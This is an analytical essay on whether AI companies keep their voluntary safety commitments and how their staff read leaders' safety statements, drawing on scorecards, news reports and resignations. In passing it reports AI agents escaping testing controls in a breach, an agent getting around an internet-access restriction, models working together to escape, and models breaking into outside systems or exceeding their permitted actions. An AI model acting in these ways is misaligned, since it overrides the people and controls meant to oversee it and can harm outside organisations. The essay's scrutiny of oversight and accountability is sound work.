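In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish the models' limitations. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

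Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, satisfied four.

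All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. But only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, met the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. To meet it, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. OpenAI scored highest overall but did not meet this indicator. This indicator probably matters most to an engineer deciding whether to report a skipped test, because it concerns whether anyone in the company could act on her report.

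A missed indicator means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence in the company's own publications. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some of them may protect their weights well but not publish the details, since these could help a thief. (The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the individual company scores it reports.) A company could also earn a point for a commitment while doing something that undermined that commitment. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

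The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The first signatories of the Business Roundtable's statement had worse records than later ones, but that study counted penalties for breaking the law, while this one counts disclosures. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven AI companies' practices already fitted the commitments better. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the companies would have disclosed anyway.

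### Culture on paper

Safety frameworks contain more specific promises, including some about how staff should behave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

Three of the criteria cover culture. For tone from the top, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50%, and Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. For risk culture, meaning whether attention to risk is part of daily work, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising safety drills and interviews with engineering teams. For a culture of speaking up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90% and xAI 75%. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains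 no promise to protect people who use it from retaliation.

These scores rate documents, and the evaluation acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it writes down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

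Comparing the two exercises for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests how little readers can learn from the documents. xAI earned its 50% for tone with statements such as that it "seriously considers safety and security", and its scores for all three culture criteria were among the better ones. Yet the index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had promised to share such results. The framework's draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published the month after Grok 4, omitted the thresholds. This looks like decoupling, and a job applicant who had read only the framework would not have known about it.

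The index has its own weaknesses. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and those who think AI could kill everyone will presumably grade more harshly than those who don't. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned about catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers modify their models.

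The index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than others do, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. In its two-page summary, the institute adds that the companies did this "despite calling publicly for a pause", but does not specify which leaders it means (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The index also concludes that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

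Small changes in wording weakened some of the promises. The framework evaluation found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several of them. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose, which the second version did not allow. The second version also named three internal councils that might review a decision, so an engineer who wanted to question a launch would have known which bodies to ask about. The third refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

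### Two promises that changed

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, around the time both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had not received the promised computing power because the company was concentrating on new products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*.

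In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed that the company would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. But TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* points out that the original 20% pledge was specifically for the group whose leaders had left.

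The change made the promise much harder to check. A member of the Superalignment team could tell whether the company was granting the team's requests for computing power. Nobody can check a promise about safety in general without knowing how much computing power OpenAI has and what it counts as safety. That might include filtering a chatbot's answers, which any company selling a chatbot would do anyway. The figure stayed at 20%, so a reader who remembered only that would not notice the change.

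Anthropic withdrew a promise more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed the commitment to a unilateral pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for a condition like this is that if one company stops while its rivals carry on, the public faces much the same danger and the company loses its influence over the technology. The previous version already went partway, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had reached the same dangerous capability, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. The argument against is that competition is the main reason a company would be tempted not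 to pause, so the pledge would lapse when people need it most. The index's reviewers called the companies' changes "moving the goalposts".

The framework evaluation credits Anthropic for publishing extensive reasons for its change, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for theirs. Changing a promise openly may be better for behavioural integrity than keeping it on the website and breaking it later. But staff also learn from the change that the company can withdraw its other promises.

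The new policy puts more weight on published reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. A promise to publish reports is more modest than a promise to pause, but outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed one section of the February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about risks from AI that does AI research. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought its sample size, questions and framing made it nearly worthless as a guide to the overall level of risk. METR later reviewed two sections of the August report.

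### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached its "Critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI reported that it had also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

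OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

This is the clearest case so far of an AI company setting a written threshold and later accepting costly restrictions. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and withheld abilities that some customers would have paid for. But it also decided for itself when the safeguards were adequate, and it first released the model only two days after officially classifying it. A sceptic could say that OpenAI announced the classification when it was ready to sell the model. A defender could answer that the company had acted since early August as if the threshold might apply, as a careful company should when a measurement is uncertain.

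OpenAI went further in two later decisions. Late in September it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so because an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do in internal tests.

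Shelving the model was probably weaker evidence of the company's commitment than it looks. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about revenue might also have waited.

The Hugging Face breach in July could explain all of these decisions without the framework, because it gave OpenAI's managers good reason to fear a second incident whatever they had promised. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause pledge in February, yet in August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had recently discovered that its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies therefore paused after an incident, although only OpenAI still had a written promise to halt at a threshold. With only two companies this proves little, but it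 suggests that the incidents mattered more than the promises.

Other pressures also favoured keeping the promise. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so keeping the promise was partly a legal obligation. OpenAI and Anthropic may both be preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome another breach just before a sale. A company that pauses normally risks falling behind its competitors, but for part of August both companies were holding something back, so each had less to lose.

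An engineer at OpenAI should therefore learn less about her leaders' sincerity from these pauses than from a voluntary one. Suppose 90% of sincere leaders and 60% of insincere ones would pause after a public breach. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that her leaders were sincere, seeing the pause would raise her estimate to only 60%, compared with 86% for the delayed launch in the earlier example.

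The framework may still have led OpenAI to disclose more than the breach alone would have, because critics could keep asking about a term that was already in a published document. In July, OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about the "Critical" threshold. By August it was discussing the threshold in public, and by September it had said that a model had crossed it.

### The promise to let outsiders in

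In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. The evaluators were to have about the same access as employees. Amodei said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, mainly because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. One of Reuters'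 sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was also odd if independence was the aim. It picked the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and already ran a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

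The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced in mid-October, is much closer to what Amodei had promised. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has this status so far. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels still need the company's approval to publish.

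On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get "deep access", including to source code, training data and unreleased models, according to OpenAI's statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and must approve in advance the researchers Transluce can speak to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman had promised.

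| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed topic for each, such as one large training run for METR |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside set categories | OpenAI chooses or approves the staff whom Apollo and Transluce speak to |
| Using what staff say | No special restriction reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing it |
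| Publishing | No veto; narrow removals that METR may criticise | Apollo must accept removals of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

For engineers, the rules about staff matter most. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. OpenAI would also have chosen her to speak to Apollo. Staff may be careful about what they say because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them blamed their dismissal on how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information.

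Two months after the promise, Anthropic had largely kept it with one evaluator, and OpenAI had kept a smaller version of it. OpenAI's agreements are a first phase, and the company says more will follow.

The promise isn't the only possible reason for either arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so some access came before Amodei's promise. In late September both companies signed a White House accord that included outside auditors. OpenAI linked its November agreements to the accord, and thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. By then a federal regulator was also investigating the industry. Rivalry may have helped, because a chief executive who refused to match Amodei's offer would have had to explain why.

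Even so, Amodei made his promise before the accord, and its terms gave people something to hold Altman to. Much of the criticism in November measured OpenAI's agreements against the phrase "employee-level access". A vaguer promise to work with outside experts would have been easy to keep and given critics much less to say.

### From company promises to staff conduct

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face breach. He called the breach the predictable result of an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found,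 according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI did say this, a court may find it hard to dismiss as puffery because the statement could be checked, as with JinkoSolar's claim about monitoring its pollution.

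The complaint also says that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. The number is as hard to interpret as a count of employee reports, because a company that watches its agents more closely will find more incidents. It also counts actions by AI agents, not misconduct by staff.

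Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general, lists several decisions that OpenAI employees made in the Hugging Face case. They decided how to test an unreleased model, whether and how to supervise it, what to do when the models began working together to escape, and how soon to resume training after a partial fix. If Altman's public statements about safety changed conduct inside OpenAI, they should have changed decisions like these. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because they don't know what the same employees would have decided without his statements.

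Most of the promises that companies have kept are ones a few senior people can keep on their own. A chief executive can shelve a model, limit who may use it or sign a contract with an evaluator, and a small policy team can publish a risk report. But running every required test before a launch depends on many engineers, and on managers who will wait for the results. A company could therefore get a high score from Wang and colleagues while its teams skipped tests every month.

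A broken promise is also a poor guide to what most staff do. If OpenAI withheld computing power from the Superalignment team, its executives broke the commitment, but the researchers on the team may have worked as carefully as anyone in the industry. The breach would count as misconduct under the definition used here, but it would not show how the engineers behaved.

Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of the missing evidence by comparing the tests a policy requires with the records of each launch, then asking staff about the gaps. METR's terms at Anthropic seem to allow this, since they cover the company's practices as well as its models. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI is designed to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. In October, however, two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation,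 spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reports that they found a number of new weaknesses.

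## How do staff at AI companies read their leaders' safety statements?

People outside an AI company mostly judge its promises by what it publishes. Employees also see which launches are delayed and which teams get computing power, and they hear what leaders say at staff meetings, so they should be better judges of what a safety statement is worth. Those who have spoken in public or to reporters read these statements in four main ways. Some think their leaders mean what they say and will act on it, while others think they mean it but will give way to competition. Others see the statements as a way to recruit people who care about safety, or as public relations.

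| How an employee reads the statement | Does the leader believe in the danger? | When will the leader act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and binding | Yes | Even when rivals carry on |
| Sincere, but competition comes first | Yes | When rivals slow down too |
| A recruiting message | Perhaps | When safety staff might otherwise leave or not join |
| Public relations | Perhaps not | When outsiders are watching |

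An employee can therefore doubt what a leader believes or what the leader will do. The earlier calculation for the engineer whose team skipped a test combined these doubts, because it counted leaders as sincere only if they would back her. Suppose instead that she is 90% sure her chief executive believes what he says about safety. But a rival is about to launch, and she thinks he would back her only 70% of the time even if he does believe it. If he would never back her when he doesn't believe it, her chance of success is 63%, well below the 80% she needs for reporting to be worthwhile.

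Even if the employee were certain of the leader's belief, her chance would be only 70%. Another speech about his worries would not be enough to make her report. A delayed launch might be, because it would show her what he does when safety and competition conflict.

### The letter that leaders and staff both signed

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several frontier AI developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

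This is good evidence that many staff and some of their leaders see the danger similarly, but much weaker evidence that staff trust those leaders to act. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down, so a chief executive risked little by signing it. It also says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. An employee who signs that is saying that her own company probably won't slow down alone, and Amodei, by signing, said much the same about Anthropic.

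akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, includes all 70 comments left by signatories. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to force all the AI labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, although most industry leaders think there is an uncomfortably high chance of disaster. Grace Atwood of Anthropic called the industry's attention to safety "well intentioned" but momentary. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet, but said he had seen it put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety.

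None of the 70 accused their leaders of insincerity. But they had reasons to be polite, since 65 of them gave their names and their bosses may have signed the same list.

In one comment, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI recalled that his company had said humans should stay in control of AI development and that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide its pace. He agreed, then called for more openness about how companies train their models and use them internally. As the theory of aspirational talk predicts, he used the company's own words to ask for more than it was doing, and he could do so whether or not its leaders had meant them.

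Two other signatories valued the letter for creating common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in all the labs, in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. An engineer who had privately worried about the pace of development could now see that hundreds of colleagues had publicly expressed a similar worry.

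The share of staff who signed differed widely between companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

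Google's share is probably too high, because people from across Google signed, while the employee count appears to cover only DeepMind. Anthropic's high share may mean that its reputation attracts people who worry about AI. But its staff also had little to fear from signing, and might even have pleased Amodei, because he had signed and Anthropic posted its support the day the letter came out. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

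More than 95% of employees in the count did not sign the letter. Some may not have seen it, and others may have thought it too alarmist or too weak. The wording also let people with quite different opinions sign. thezvi calls part of it "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and a policy expert who had spoken to many signatories told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The letter is therefore a poor measure of how worried staff are, and it didn't cover their views of their leaders.

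### Believing the leader and leaving anyway

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on training models, and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. His posts spread widely, and many people took them as an attack on the companies' honesty.

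He also claimed, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, leaders' public statements understate their concern, which makes it less likely that they are exaggerating the danger for publicity.

Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning AI more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

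Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and worked for the same company, but Hubinger stayed. They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether it was right to continue under pressure to race, and perhaps about how Anthropic would behave in future. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He feared that a company under such pressure eventually has to cut corners.

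Coxon's testimony is therefore better evidence of what staff expect than of misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and someone who trains models may not see how leaders decide whether to launch one. His account of what executives say in private is second-hand for everyone else. It is more believable because he gave up money to speak out, leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), though he still owned shares in OpenAI. That sacrifice is evidence of his own sincerity but not of his leaders'.

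Two researchers had resigned publicly in February 2026, and both wrote about the pressures on the companies. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that she expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's published principles, but she worried about later ones because advertising revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. Like Coxon, she expected a problem she hadn't yet seen. She was concerned about privacy and the manipulation of users, not catastrophic risk, but the same reasoning would apply to a safety framework.

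Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, whose work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His resignation letter said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". It doesn't name a decision he thought was wrong, so readers can't tell whether he had seen a broken commitment or only felt uneasy.

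### What staff said to each other

Public resignations may reveal more about the people who resign than about their colleagues. Messages that employees send each other are better evidence in one respect, because the writers aren't trying to impress the public. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* on a group chat among Anthropic workers that The New York Times had seen. One employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." Another said Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and that this was a good thing.

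These messages make it hard to argue that staff only pretend to worry about AI to promote their employer. But they are a handful of messages from one chat, and people who join a chat about the dangers of AI are likely to agree with each other. "We" may also have meant the people in the chat, not the company.

The same week, Sam Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down if rival labs did too, according to two people who were there. This was close to what he said in public, which is some evidence that leaders tell staff and outsiders the same thing. An employee who heard him would have had good reason to think that he was sincere, but also that competition came first, because the slowdown depended on rivals.

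Leaders may not be free to meet that condition. Isaac and Conger's sources said the companies feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors. The companies also faced competition from Chinese developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Leaders in that position can sincerely want to slow down and still not do it, but leaders who never wanted to slow down can use the same pressures as an excuse.

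Some staff tried to make the companies keep their word. The Irish Times describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and urged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. Its founders seem to think a commitment works if staff insist on it, since they would see no need for the group if they thought the commitments completely binding, and little to enforce if they thought them empty. BankTrack's campaigners treated the banks' promises in much the same way.

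Six of Isaac and Conger's sources said that some AI workers were also urging top executives to pause development. Coxon's resignation seems to have prompted more of this kind of speaking up. A leader's statement may have had less to do with it, since Amodei published his essay on slowing down only on the Saturday after the resignation. But asking for a pause differs from reporting that a colleague skipped a test, because staff who ask for a pause join many colleagues in an argument about policy and accuse nobody in particular.

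### When staff doubt what leaders will do

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is stronger evidence of a gap between words and actions, because he complained about something that had already happened. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led the team that didn't get the computing power it was promised, so he was hardly neutral, but few people were better placed to know whether the team had what it needed.

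Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, said he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". He added that OpenAI and others had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach, according to The Spokesman-Review. A company spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", which is ethics talk and gave staff nothing to check. Kokotajlo must have had some hope before he lost it, which suggests that OpenAI's early statements had at least partly persuaded him. If the company had never talked about safety, he might not have been disappointed, but he might not have joined either.

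By November 2026, the doubts were about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Staff with direct knowledge of the matter feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

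OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. The delay is the most useful detail for staff, because the people working on the model know whether it happened and why. The other statements let the companies decide later what would make them slow down.

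Employees at several companies also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's claim that more senior people are more concerned. The employees and Marks may have meant different people, since the head of a research team is senior but isn't an executive. Executives might also worry about AI in general without knowing how badly a particular model did in recent tests. Treviño and colleagues found that top managers are often the last to hear about problems in a company's culture, and the same could be true of problems with its models.

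If executives are out of touch in this way, staff would have to judge both whether the chief executive means what he says and whether their reports will reach him. An engineer could believe that he is frightened of AI and would act on her report, but still expect it not to reach him.

### Is it public relations?

The suspicion that safety warnings are marketing comes mostly from outside the companies. Axios describes critics who say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour established companies. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed the July letter complained that many outsiders still think the capabilities "might be marketing". An anonymous signatory at Meta partly agreed with the outsiders, writing that people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of the most advanced models, but still worried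 about attacks on hospitals and asked governments to legislate.

The private messages and Coxon's lost shares are evidence that many researchers believe their own warnings, but they don't show that everything a company publishes about safety is sincere. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that when Bloomberg asked Google about the July letter, the company replied that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society". A Google engineer could reasonably regard that statement as public relations and still trust the company's safety researchers.

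A chief executive who warns that AI could kill everyone may believe it, and also know that the warning makes his product sound powerful. Staff who want to know how he will treat their reports can look at what he does when a warning would cost the company money, whichever motive is stronger.

### A reason to join

Statements about safety help companies recruit. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes his new job as almost the same as his old one. Lazzaro argues that a demonstrated commitment to safety may become more important in competing for researchers, some of whom had reportedly received pay packages of up to $10 million. Anthropic had gained most from competing on safety, and its founders had left OpenAI partly because they feared it was putting commercial products first.

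One researcher's move is weak evidence, because Anthropic may also have offered him more money or better colleagues. But a recruiting message can affect conduct even if the leader who wrote it only wanted to fill jobs, because it changes who works at the company. Leaders then have a selfish reason to honour the message, because they need to keep those people.

The same reputation can also lead to disappointment. Sharma and Coxon both left the company that had benefited from Leike's move, Sharma in the month it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Neither is known to have left because of that change. Still, if people who joined for safety are the first to leave, those who remain may agree more easily with each other.

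### Principles and product launches

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers described a disconnect between their companies' policies, practices and results.

Workers who raised ethical problems faced three obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, so ethics work had to compete with deadlines. Companies also rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and scattered the knowledge that these workers relied on. As a result, they took on much of the risk personally, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

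An engineer who wants to run a skipped test can face obstacles even when her chief executive is sincere about safety, and a sincere speech wouldn't remove them. Everyone would notice if the test delayed the launch by a week, but not if it prevented an accident. Her manager's targets may include the launch date but not the test. If the company has just merged her team with another, she may not know who is responsible for the testing policy.

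The study predates the most intense competition between frontier AI developers, and ethics work on ordinary products differs from testing whether a model can help to build weapons. Its interviews with ethics staff also leave out the product managers they argued with, who might say that the ethics staff asked for too much or asked too late. Still, the obstacles match what staff at AI companies have said since. In testimonies on the website frominside.ai, staff call their concern about AI sincere but say that building models earns more praise than caution does.

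Staff watch whom their leaders reward. If a chief executive talks about safety every week but congratulates only the teams that launch on time, staff learn to prioritise launching on time.

### Whose opinions are missing?

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak, so it can be misleading. On Trask's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI employ about 16,000 people between them. If only 1% of those people distrusted their leaders on safety, that would be 160 people, more than enough to supply Mills with two dozen sources. She could have found the same number if 60% did. Her report shows that the fears exist and that some well-informed people share them, but it can't show how common they are.

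Employees who stay and say nothing may also have mixed motives. Many own shares whose value could fall if the public lost confidence in the company, and Anthropic has since sold shares on the stock market. Coxon had to stay for six months before any of his shares vested, so a new employee with doubts has a financial reason to wait before leaving. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before leaving, and had presumably kept their shares.

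Departures can make a company's staff look more trusting than before. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees doubt that their leaders will keep their safety promises. If 100 of the doubters leave and the company replaces them with 100 people who believe the promises, the share of doubters falls from 30% to 20%, even though the leaders haven't changed and nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

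Only a representative survey could show how common each view is, and no company or outside researcher seems to have published one. About 360 replies from a random sample of Anthropic's staff would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share who trust their leaders, if the people who replied were typical. More of its employees than that signed the July letter. Getting honest replies from typical staff would be difficult, because people who fear for their jobs may not believe that a survey is anonymous.

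Until someone does this, claims that staff in general trust or distrust their leaders go beyond the evidence. The companies may already have relevant answers, since many large employers regularly ask staff what they think of management. If they do, outsiders can't learn much from the lack of published results, because a company might be hiding bad results or might treat all its staff surveys as confidential.

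A useful survey would ask staff separately whether the chief executive believes what he says about safety and whether he would delay a launch over a failed test. It would also ask about the employee's own manager, and compare answers between safety teams and product teams. METR's researchers at Anthropic could try something like this, since staff there may talk to them much as they would to a colleague. It would be harder at OpenAI, where the company chooses or approves which staff two of its assessors can speak to.

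## Do safety commitments help staff at AI companies report concerns?

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, his exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to speak negatively about the company. VentureBeat reported that he gave up vested shares so that he could criticise OpenAI. That spring, the news site Vox published leaked documents showing that OpenAI had used coercive tactics on former employees. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements.

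An OpenAI spokesperson called rigorous debate "crucial" that year, but the company's paperwork attached a financial penalty to criticism. An employee would have learned more about OpenAI's attitude to criticism from the paperwork than from the spokesperson's statement.

The agreements applied to people who were leaving, so they didn't stop an engineer from telling her manager about a skipped test. But they weakened her position if he ignored her, because she could no longer leave and tell the public without risking her shares. In the earlier calculation, she had to be 80% sure of success before reporting, because retaliation would hurt her four times as much as success would benefit her. If the risk to her shares made it nine times as much, she would have to be 90% sure, and even seeing her chief executive delay a profitable launch would not make her that confident.

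### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

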